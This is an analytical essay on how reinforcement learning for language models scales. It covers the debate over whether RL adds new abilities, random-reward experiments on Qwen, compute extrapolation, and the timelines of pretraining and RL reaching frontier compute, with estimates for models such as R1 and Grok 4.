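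A model with hundreds of attempts could sometimes guess a numerical answer correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the problems that the base model solved least often. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems from a set of school-level word problems, and for 5 of 6 from AIME. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests. They also tested a distilled model, which is trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. It beat the base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect new abilities when a model acquires them.

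Later work reached similar results in other settings. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that more questions lost a verified solution after RL than gained one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% on a single attempt, so RL had not made them newly solvable.

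### The replies to Yue

The first reply was that the RL runs had been too short. ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, argued that prolonged RL lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling, according to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two results. (RLVR stands for RL with verifiable rewards, the field's name for RL on checkable tasks.) The paper argues that training first concentrates the model on answers it already favours, which narrows the range of problems it can solve, and that with continued training the model explores less likely answers and the range widens again.

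Duration alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. In the table above, coverage fell faster in the last 150 steps than in the first 150. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

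They explain this by the number of attempts the model makes at each problem during training, which is typically eight. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 for that problem is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is 1 to fourteen decimal places. More training on the problem can't raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on fewer kinds of answer, which can leave it unable to solve other problems. Pass@256 can improve only on problems where all eight attempts fail.

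But GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Chen and colleagues used a different update and trained only on problems with no observed success. With no correct answer to reinforce, such an update can work only by making the failed answers less likely, yet it raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They also followed individual problems through ordinary training. Some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when training makes new ones solvable.

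Cai and colleagues got larger gains by training the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems before running RL. They chose problems that the model could barely solve, or just failed to solve, in 256 attempts. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points above the base models', whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The improvement appeared in models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. But training on the stronger model's solutions is a small amount of distillation, which everyone agrees can add abilities, so this result is not evidence that RL adds them unaided.

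Neither side can settle the question by counting successes, because the limit on attempts is arbitrary. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some "newly solvable" problems were probably just solved rarely before. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough attempts, even random text would contain a correct solution. It is more useful to ask what RL changes in practice. If it raises a success rate from one in 10,000 to one in two, a user needs about two attempts instead of 10,000. When answers are hard to check, the rare success was useless before RL because nobody could have picked it out.

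These results suggest that the base model may set a limit on RL, but the trained models were still far below that limit, so the results don't show that RL fails to scale. After 450 steps, the Qwen model's pass@1 was 28.3%, about 41 points below its base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and all left a gap of more than 40 points. RL could therefore produce large gains for some time without adding anything new in their sense. The possible limit matters more to a forecaster who expects RL to continue for many orders of magnitude on the same base model. Such a limit would fit the chess experiments described earlier, in which better pretraining went with a higher RL ceiling.

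### Quirks of one model family

In the most damaging experiment, a group at the University of Washington trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, with several kinds of reward, most of them defective and one of them random. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter article by one of the collaborators, gives the gains on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

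| What earned a reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 24.6 |
| The answer the model gave most often | 23.2 |
| A correct answer, with a single training problem | 21.4 |
| An incorrect answer | 21.2 |
| Putting the answer in a box, right or wrong | 19.8 |
| Nothing: rewards assigned by chance | 15.8 |

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports gains of 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. In both sets of figures, using correct rewards instead of random ones added only about 8 or 9 points. A researcher who tested only correct rewards would have credited the whole gain to learning from correct answers.

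With random rewards, models from the Llama and OLMo 2 families improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, an exam written after the model's release.

The original group suggested that random rewards, which should push a model in no particular direction, had a consistent effect because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. The limit restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so random updates can strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to solve mathematics problems by writing code, even when it can't run it, and it does this well. Training with defective rewards raised the share of answers that used code from about 65% to more than 90%, and accuracy rose too. According to Interconnects, runs without clipping supported this explanation.

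A second explanation is contamination, where the model saw the test questions during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because MATH's training and validation problems are so similar. A third group attributes the gains to the strength of the model, arguing that clipping has too small an effect to explain them and that random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

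*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the view that the starting model's existing behaviour matters more than its model family. It reports training a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction prompts some useful behaviour, which random updates can then reinforce. The paper proposes using such runs to measure how much a model can improve without information about correctness. They would be a good control for RL scaling studies, because researchers could subtract the gain from random rewards and check whether the remainder grows with compute.

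This problem is serious for claims based only on Qwen2.5 and older mathematics benchmarks. It affects both sides of the pass@k debate, including Chen and colleagues, whose main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself. Tan and colleagues' scaling curves came mostly from the wider Qwen2.5 family, but the same formula also fitted Llama 3, which is somewhat reassuring.

A long climb is much harder to explain this way. A model that already uses code in 90% of its answers can gain little from using it more, so strengthening such a habit should produce a quick rise and then a plateau. The same applies to formatting. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that most of the benefit of short RL runs came from presenting answers in the expected form, and that longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning. The gains in OpenAI's o1 and o3 charts, which continue over four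 orders of magnitude of RL compute, can't come mainly from such effects unless the model had a long series of useful habits to strengthen one after another.

Interconnects likewise concludes that academic experiments use too little compute to show what RL does at large scale. It quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who argued that programs had learned through RL to play Go and chess beyond human level, and that nothing in the algorithm prevents RL from giving language models new knowledge. Yue and colleagues had already addressed this comparison, arguing that a Go program chooses among a few hundred moves, while a language model has so many possible answers that it finds rewards only by staying close to what it learned in pretraining. They suggested that better exploration, or longer interaction with an environment that responds, might remove this limit. Companies have since moved toward that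 kind of training, so the academic results may describe an early form of RL better than the current one.

### Gains beyond the trained range

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can benefit from more inference compute. Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens on a task during RL. It may improve only until its budget reaches 100,000 tokens, or it may still be improving at a million. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation. The term can also apply to other ways of using more compute, such as having more copies of a model work together.

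Under this definition, a single very long training task would raise the maximum without teaching the model much. Tillman therefore sets the boundary, N, so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that use no more than N each. Two numbers describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain past N divided by the gain that the curve below N would predict. If a model scores 50% at N, and the trend below N implies 60% at ten times N, an actual score of 55% gives a slope of 0.5.

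Tillman thinks there is fairly good evidence that o1 and R1 were of the first kind, and that companies began to master the second only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some subjects. He expects it to work best where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and computer security. Outsiders can't easily check when this happened, because companies don't publish how much compute their models used per task in training. MIRI found that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, as compute extrapolation would predict, but developers such as Microsoft AI have also trained on longer answers, which would have the same effect.

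If Tillman is right, Ord's comparison at equal length understates what recent RL achieves, because part of its value appears only when the model works far longer than it did in training. Such extrapolation may also reduce the compute needed to scale RL. An attempt ten times as long takes at least ten times the compute to generate, so a developer whose models extrapolate well can train on shorter tasks and run the longest ones only when customers request them.

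## When a system counts as scaled, and how long pretraining took

A sound scaling curve doesn't show when the full-size system will arrive, so forecasters look at how long earlier methods took to scale. Pretraining is the best-documented case. It took between four months and nearly six years, depending on which start and end dates are used. Each choice accounts for about half of that spread, and the end date depends on what counts as a scaled system.

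### Four tests for a scaled system

The simplest test is whether a method uses about as much compute as the largest training runs of its time. Epoch AI calls a model a frontier model if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Soon after release, this test can give a date for any method whose compute someone can estimate. It also suits forecasters, who care about the interval because scaling a method is cheap only until it reaches the frontier. For a method that takes up only part of a run, such as RL, the test should count only the compute used for that method, because otherwise a brief RL stage on top of a very large base model would pass.

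Another test is how fast compute is growing. Compute for a method that is still catching up can grow much faster than the world's supply of chips, but compute for a method at the frontier can't do so for long. Epoch AI found that compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024, but among the ten largest, growth slowed around mid-2020 to about fivefold a year, close to the rate for frontier models of all kinds. The slowdown was sharper for the GPT models. Their compute rose about 160-fold in the 15 months from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or almost 60-fold a year, then about 70-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or 4.4-fold a year.

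Epoch AI tentatively explains an earlier slowdown, in frontier models of all kinds, by suggesting that experiments had long been small compared with the hardware available, and that going beyond roughly 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters, which take longer to assemble. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists larger clusters as probably the biggest driver of growth in frontier compute since 2018, ahead of longer training and better hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computing power used for frontier runs grows 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.3-fold growth in the world's stock of Nvidia chips.

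Slower growth in training compute is probably the best sign that a method has used up its cheap increases, but it takes years to confirm. With data up to May 2024, Epoch AI could only date the slowdown for language models to between April 2019 and December 2021, so the test is little use for a method that may have scaled last year.

A forecaster could also wait until a company builds hardware for the method. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote that over the previous two years it and Microsoft's Azure had designed a supercomputer "from the ground up" for its workload. It had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as the system's first "test run". A company that pays for such a machine must be confident in the method. But a method that runs well on existing machines may reach the frontier without custom hardware, as GPT-3 did before OpenAI began this project.

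The last test, wide commercial use, is easy to date and matters most to the public, but it depends heavily on product decisions. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT in November as a free research preview, based on a model that had finished training early that year. The blogger Willison (2025) recalls a *Forbes* report that OpenAI nearly didn't release it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the magazine, "None of us were that enamored by it." Holding it back would have delayed wide use even though the underlying model was already trained.

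The essayist Gwern, a close observer of AI, did not foresee ChatGPT. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a review from May 2022, Gwern predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give people direct access to their models. Gwern later called this the review's most important wrong prediction.

| Test | When pretraining passed it |
|---|---|
| Compute comparable to the largest runs | Between February 2019 and May 2020, depending on how strictly one reads "comparable" |
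| Growth limited by hardware | Around mid-2020, with a range from April 2019 to December 2021 |
| Hardware built for the method | Early 2022, with GPT-3.5 |
| Wide commercial use | From November 2022, with ChatGPT |

The compute test is the most useful for comparing methods because it doesn't depend on a company's product plans or years of later data. The other dates are still worth reporting, since people who say pretraining took four or five years often mean one of them.

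### The pretraining chronology

The compute figures below come from Epoch AI's list of notable models. The last column compares each model with the largest earlier run on the same list.

| Date | Event | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to the largest earlier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer | 7.4 × 10^18 | 1/900 |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1/480 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.9 × 10^21 | About 1/5 |
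| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws | – | – |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 times |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10^24 | About the same |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8 times |

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, and spent much of the time between on testing and safety work.

The estimates are fairly reliable for models whose size and data are public. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the 6ND formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives almost the same figure. The paper's figure for Google's LaMDA, 5.5 × 10^23, is about 50% higher than Epoch AI's 3.6 × 10^23. GPT-4's estimate is much less certain, but even if the true figure were a tenth of it, GPT-4 would have used more than three-quarters as much compute as the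 largest earlier run, so it was very probably at the frontier.

Estimates of the frontier itself can differ far more. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, learned by playing against itself. OpenAI's 2018 estimate of its training compute is about half of what GPT-3 later used, while the figure in Epoch AI's list is about 250 times lower than OpenAI's. The gap may come from how they count the games the program played to generate its training data, which took most of its compute. If OpenAI's figure is right, GPT-2 used only about 1% as much compute as the largest earlier run, instead of a fifth. The same problem arises for RL on language models, where much of the compute goes into generating answers.

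GPT-2 was already among the five largest runs on Epoch AI's list, so it passes the top-ten test. If a fifth of the largest run is too small to count, larger language model runs followed within months. XLNet, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, reached about 70% of the largest earlier run in June 2019, and Nvidia's Megatron-LM became the largest run on the list that September. Google's chatbot Meena tied for first place in January 2020, the same month Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws.

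Pretraining had therefore reached the frontier by the time anyone published a formula for how it scales. GPT-3 still marks the clearest end date, because it used almost three times as much compute as any earlier run on the list and no other model matched it for 15 months.

### How long pretraining took

| From | To GPT-3 (May 2020) | To the end of GPT-4's training (August 2022) | To ChatGPT (November 2022) | To GPT-4's release (March 2023) |
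|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (June 2017) | 2 years 11 months | 5 years 2 months | 5 years 5 months | 5 years 9 months |
| GPT-1 (June 2018) | 1 year 11 months | 4 years 2 months | 4 years 5 months | 4 years 9 months |
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 1 year 3 months | 3 years 6 months | 3 years 9 months | 4 years 1 month |
| Kaplan and colleagues (January 2020) | 4 months | 2 years 7 months | 2 years 10 months | 3 years 2 months |

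Measured from a published scaling demonstration to a system with frontier compute, the interval is four months. Both papers came from OpenAI, and Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei worked on both. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, cited the smooth trend in loss as a reason to expect gains from a larger model. OpenAI presumably knew about the trend before publishing it, so the four months mostly measure the gap between two publications.

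Other companies took longer. The next language model on Epoch AI's list to match GPT-3's compute was Jurassic-1-Jumbo, which the Israeli company AI21 Labs released in August 2021, 19 months after Kaplan and colleagues' paper.

Developers had also been scaling up without a formula. Brown and colleagues list transformer language models growing from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, and say that every increase brought improvements. GPT-2 probably did the most to persuade people. Pretraining took 15 months to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3. For most purposes this is a better figure than four months, because it starts when outsiders could first see that much larger transformers were worth building, although they didn't yet have a curve to extrapolate.

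The longer figures include other kinds of delay. Counting from the transformer adds the 31 months before anyone published a scaling law for it, and counting to ChatGPT adds the 30 months after GPT-3 reached the frontier. The four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 are a reasonable estimate of the wait between an impressive early model and a very capable one, but pretraining compute grew at the ordinary frontier rate for most of that time. A forecaster who applies those four years to a new method assumes that it must also wait for several generations of hardware.

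### How observers judged GPT-3

The evidence for scaling looked much less decisive in May 2020 than it does now. Brown and colleagues described their approach to GPT-3 as "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, its data and the length of training. GPT-3 could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. On TriviaQA, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several, matching the best models trained specially for trivia questions. But it did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference.

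The blogger nostalgebraist, an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, responded within days with a post titled *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. It made several objections.

- GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2". GPT-2 had shown the power of much larger transformers when people didn't know about it, but by 2020 everyone did.
- One chart showed GPT-3 doing better with one example than with none, but hardly improving with more. This was weak evidence that the model learned as it went along.
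- The arithmetic tests gave GPT-3 50 worked examples, when nobody who could add would need so many to understand the task.
- On SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests, GPT-3 did only moderately well.
- The paper gave little attention to one of its most interesting results, in which the model correctly used invented words in all six attempts.

Several of these points were fair, and the post didn't claim that scaling had stopped working. Its main complaint was that the paper contained no new idea. That was a reasonable complaint for researchers, but a forecaster should have reacted differently, because even a dull result is important evidence for the trend if it shows that a model ten times larger than its predecessors performs as the trend predicts.

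In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern admitted expecting a model of at most about 100 billion parameters. Based on the results of Meena, Megatron-LM and other large models, Gwern had thought the scaling curves were starting to bend, which would have made anything larger hard to justify. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and its curve showed no sign of bending. Gwern put its training cost at about $5 million and concluded that models with trillions of parameters were affordable, at perhaps $10 million to $100 million each.

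Gwern expected developers to scale GPT-3 up by a factor of 100 to 1,000. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and Grok 4 about 1,600 times as much, so this was a good forecast. Gwern was less successful at predicting how people would respond, writing that few organisations were likely to change their research plans because of GPT-3 and that an arms race was even less likely.

Opinion changed within the year. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, gave Brown and colleagues an Outstanding Paper award in 2020. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, says that several participants expected the trends to continue in much larger models.

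In May 2022, Gwern wrote that nostalgebraist's verdict had been the consensus at first. According to Gwern, researchers were saying half a year later that they had expected GPT-3's success all along, and by 2022 many found it too obvious to be interesting. Gwern strongly supports scaling, and this account may exaggerate how widely people dismissed GPT-3. Gwern also still considered scaling a minority view in 2022, two years after the curve had passed its test, so a forecaster who waited for experts to agree would have been at least two years late.

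### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network for each token, took longer to scale than pretraining did by the same test. Google Brain and Jagiellonian University published an early version, MoE-Multi, in January 2017. By Epoch AI's figures, it used 9.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about a seventieth of the compute of the largest earlier run. Google's Switch Transformer followed in January 2021 with 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's compute. That put it in the top ten, so by Epoch AI's definition the method took four years to reach the frontier.

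After that the public record becomes harder to follow. Google's GLaM, announced in December 2021, used slightly more compute than GPT-3. Two years later, Mistral's well-known Mixtral model used only about 1.5% as much as Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced the same month. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's design. Forecasters can't precisely date when a method reached the frontier if they can't tell which of the largest models use it.

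The early and later models also may not have used the same method. In 2022 Gwern still doubted that the standard way of sending each token to a few experts was the right one. According to a later note, the best designs of 2025, which use many small experts alongside a part that is always active, barely resemble those of 2021. If the 2025 designs count as a new method, the interval should start later than 2017. Mixtures of experts save compute, so comparing FLOP may also understate how much they contribute.

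### Methods that never scaled

Histories of scaling include pretraining and mixtures of experts because those methods worked. These histories usually start from today's large systems and trace each one back to an early result. They leave out methods that looked promising at small scale but never led to a large system, so the average time from early result to large system in these histories is shorter than a forecaster should expect for a new method.

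Suppose researchers demonstrate ten methods. Four reach full scale, after one, one, two and four years, and the other six still haven't after five years. The four successes took two years on average, but only three of the ten methods scaled within two years, and only four within five. The average measures how long scaling takes when it happens, but not how likely it is to happen.

Gato is an example of a method that such a list would leave out. DeepMind introduced it in May 2022 as a single network that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm. It used 4 × 10^21 FLOP, about a six-hundredth of the compute of PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time. Gwern hoped for a much larger successor within two years. Gwern later wrote that the project ended when Google merged its two AI labs after ChatGPT's success and told DeepMind to focus on a competing language model, Gemini.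 Similar approaches had only recently begun to appear at larger scale, possibly in Gemini's robotics models.

The decision to stop is weak evidence about whether Gato would have scaled, since Google had a more urgent use for the researchers and chips. A fair list would record Gato's interval as at least three years. Leaving it out would make the other intervals look more typical than they are.

Neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps the best, failed in a different way. A Google Brain experiment from November 2016 used 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which was a third as much compute as the largest run on Epoch AI's list and more than went into GPT-2 over two years later. The method therefore passed the compute test immediately. But in 2022 Gwern, who had once been very interested in the approach, judged that the work had wasted compute that would have achieved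 more in a larger standard model. A single large run can show that a company was willing to fund a method, but it takes later runs to show that the method was worth the money.

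## How long reinforcement learning took

By the compute test, RL took about ten months to scale, from OpenAI's o1 charts in September 2024 to xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. That is somewhat shorter than the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The end date is much less certain than GPT-3's, though, because it depends on xAI's statements about its own run, and xAI gave only ratios.

### The RL chronology

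| Date | Event | Time until Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI reportedly starts work on reasoning models | 1.5 to 2.5 years |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced GRPO | 17 months |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and its scaling charts | 10 months |
| December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 and announces o3 | 7 months |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 6 months |
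| April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 | 3 months |
| July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 | – |

DeepSeekMath is best treated as a proof of concept because it introduced an algorithm and tried it on a small mathematics model. The o1 charts were the first public evidence that more RL compute kept improving performance, so the interval from scaling demonstration to scaled system starts with them.

OpenAI must have seen its own curves before it published them. Epoch AI mentions reports that the company had worked on reasoning models since 2023, which would mean the project started at least nine months before o1-preview. OpenAI presumably also knew about its pretraining scaling laws before publishing them. But OpenAI built GPT-3 itself, whereas in the RL case one company published the demonstration and another announced the scaled system. The ten months therefore measure how long a well-funded competitor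 took to catch up with and extend a public result. We don't know when OpenAI's own RL runs reached a similar size.

xAI also had private evidence. xAI wrote that it noticed scaling trends while working on the reasoning version of Grok 3, which came out in early 2025, and that these suggested it could do much more RL. Counted from then, xAI took roughly five months.

DeepSeek followed OpenAI even more quickly, though with far less compute. Lockwood points out in notes on R1 that the model appeared only about a month after the version of o1 that DeepSeek compared it with. So other companies could reproduce the method within months, and the remaining question is how soon they could scale it up.

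### How much compute the early models used

Epoch AI's estimates for three early reasoning models show how uncertain the starting point is. It used a different method for each.

- For R1, Epoch AI estimated that the model wrote about two trillion tokens during RL. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes another 6, and R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token. That comes to roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 20% of the compute for pretraining its base model, DeepSeek-V3.
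- For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Nvidia said that RL took 140,000 hours on H100 chips. Epoch AI assumed that the chips achieved 30% of their peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, which gives about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The original base model had taken 4 × 10^25.
- For Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI multiplied 90 training steps by 64 problems, 8 attempts at each problem and 10,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 460 million tokens. With 14 billion parameters and 6 operations per parameter, that is about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The figure of 10,000 tokens is the visual midpoint of a graph, and the true average may differ.

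DeepSeek has since reported that training R1 cost $294,000, according to CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The figure excludes the base model, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million for the RL stage alone, which now looks much too high.

We can convert this $294,000 cost into compute. DeepSeek-V3 took 2,788,000 chip-hours at an estimated cost of $5,576,000, as Willison noted, or $2 per chip-hour. At that price, $294,000 pays for 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 took. Even if every chip had run at its full 16-bit speed, that would produce only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Epoch AI's estimate.

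RL runs chips far below their peak speed. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI article about Chinese developers, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that RL achieves between 5% and 20% of peak. On that assumption, R1's RL took roughly 3 × 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, or 1% to 4% of pretraining. Using 8-bit arithmetic would raise these figures, but probably not enough to close the gap with pretraining. R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra used almost the same number of chip-hours, on chips with the same peak speed, so most of the apparent fourfold difference in their estimated compute probably comes from the different estimation methods.

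Benchmark scores can't correct errors in estimates of training compute. Nvidia's model owed part of its score to imitating R1, and nobody outside OpenAI knows o1's size. Epoch AI suspects that o1 is larger than R1 because it costs more to run, in which case each token of RL would also have taken more compute. It adds that OpenAI's longer experience may have made its training more efficient than DeepSeek's, or that a shortage of chips may have forced DeepSeek to be more efficient than OpenAI.

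A developer can also get the same score with different mixtures of pretraining and RL. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks. An estimate of GPT-5's training compute based on its scores would therefore have been too high. The article illustrates the tenfold saving in pretraining from RL with an example in which $20 million of pretraining followed by $2 million of the new kind of RL matches $200 million of pretraining followed by $2 million of older methods.

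### From $1 million to hundreds of millions

Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek gives an insider's view of RL spending just before it rose sharply. He wrote that spending on the RL stage was "small for all players" and called the moment a "crossover point", when a powerful new method was early on its scaling curve and could improve quickly. He gave the example of raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million, and the cost DeepSeek later published for R1 falls between those figures. But Epoch AI wasn't sure whether he had a particular model in mind, and he could only have guessed at other companies' budgets.

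Amodei added that companies were aiming for hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. Epoch AI converts hundreds of millions of dollars into compute using DeepSeek-V3 as a reference, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $6 million. At that rate, a budget about a hundred times larger buys on the order of 10^26 FLOP, close to the largest training runs of the time.

xAI seems to have spent that much within six months. If half of the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 went to RL, the RL stage cost about $245 million. That is more than 800 times the published cost of R1.

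### Grok 4's launch chart

xAI presented the comparison on a slide at the launch. The slide showed Grok 4 with the same amount of pretraining as Grok 3, and with an equally large amount of RL on top. It had no numbers for compute. xAI's written announcement supports the slide in general terms, since it describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips and "over an order of magnitude more compute" than before. It also includes a chart of accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rising with compute, but that axis has no numbers either. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports the increase in RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as tenfold.

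Together, these statements imply that Grok 3's RL had already used about a tenth as much compute as its pretraining. On Epoch AI's cost estimate, that RL would have cost about $25 million, weeks after Amodei described RL spending as small everywhere. xAI may have been ahead of its competitors without Amodei knowing, or the slide's comparison may have been looser than it appeared.

The most important ambiguity is whether "compute" on the slide means chip time or arithmetic operations. In pretraining, a chip processes many tokens at once. In RL, the model writes its answers one token at a time, and chips spend much of that time moving parameters out of memory instead of calculating. Denain and Wu assume chips run at 15% to 35% of peak speed in pretraining. For RL, they give 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. If we take the middle of each range, RL with the same chip time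 as pretraining would use between a seventh and two-fifths as many operations.

| If the slide compares | RL relative to pretraining, in FLOP | RL compute, if pretraining took 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 100% | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Chip time, with the higher RL efficiency | About 40% | 10^26 |
| Chip time, with the lower RL efficiency | About 14% | 3.5 × 10^25 |

Even the lowest figure exceeds the total for GPT-4's training. GPT-2 passed the loosest version of the compute test with about a fifth of the compute of the largest earlier run, so Grok 4's RL would pass or narrowly miss that version under any of these readings. The RL would pass a strict version only if the slide compares operations.

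Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 relies largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague", so it isn't an independent check. Its numbers are also hard to reconcile. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours and about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would require the chips to run at 56% of their 16-bit peak. That would be high for pretraining and extremely high for a run that was half RL. xAI may have used faster 8-bit arithmetic, or the FLOP total may be too high. The timing is plausible, since half of those hours would occupy 200,000 chips for about 26 days and xAI had around five months between the two models.

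### Epoch AI's forecast and what happened

Epoch AI published its forecast in May 2025, two months before Grok 4. The forecast was based on the tenfold increase between o1 and o3. OpenAI announced the two models a little over three months apart and released the full versions a little over four months apart, so Epoch AI supposed that RL compute might keep growing tenfold every three to five months. If the largest RL runs were then near its estimate for R1, they were a little over two orders of magnitude below the largest training runs, which had passed 10^26 FLOP. At that pace, the gap would close in 7 to 11 months, and Epoch AI concluded that RL compute would probably catch up by 2026. After that, it expected RL compute to grow about fourfold a year, the rate it then estimated for total training compute.

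Even if Epoch AI overestimated R1's compute tenfold, this forecast would shift by only three to five months, the time the largest RL runs would need to grow by another order of magnitude at the forecast rate.

| Forecast | Evidence since |
|---|---|
| RL compute grows tenfold every three to five months | Tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4, in about five months |
| RL reaches the frontier by about 2026 | Grok 4 in July 2025, if the slide compares operations |
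| Growth then slows to about fourfold a year | Outsiders can't yet tell |

For xAI, then, the forecast was about right on speed, but its date was slightly too late. Even after Grok 4, Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that RL compute across the industry was still growing much faster than pretraining compute, and that this probably couldn't last for much more than a year. That moved the expected slowdown from around the start of 2026 to late 2026 or a little after. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI couldn't scale RL to GPT-4.5's level of compute in time for GPT-5 because it lacked the experiments and training problems the method still needed.

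Developers that publish more about their training were further behind. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), DeepSeek's report on the model of that name, puts the budget for all post-training, not only RL, at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. R1's published cost was about 5% of V3's, so the share seems to have at least doubled in eleven months, a much slower rise than Epoch AI had forecast for the frontier. The report also says that developers of openly available models were spending too little on post-training, and lists this among the reasons they were falling behind the leading companies.

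Cursor, which makes a programming tool, is the clearest second example of a company whose RL compute caught up with pretraining compute. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, from early 2026, describes scaling RL 20-fold in a few months on the same base model. Post-training then used more compute than the base model's pretraining, and scores on Cursor's own coding tests were still rising. This shows that RL can use more compute than pretraining without breaking down, at least for a model specialised in programming.

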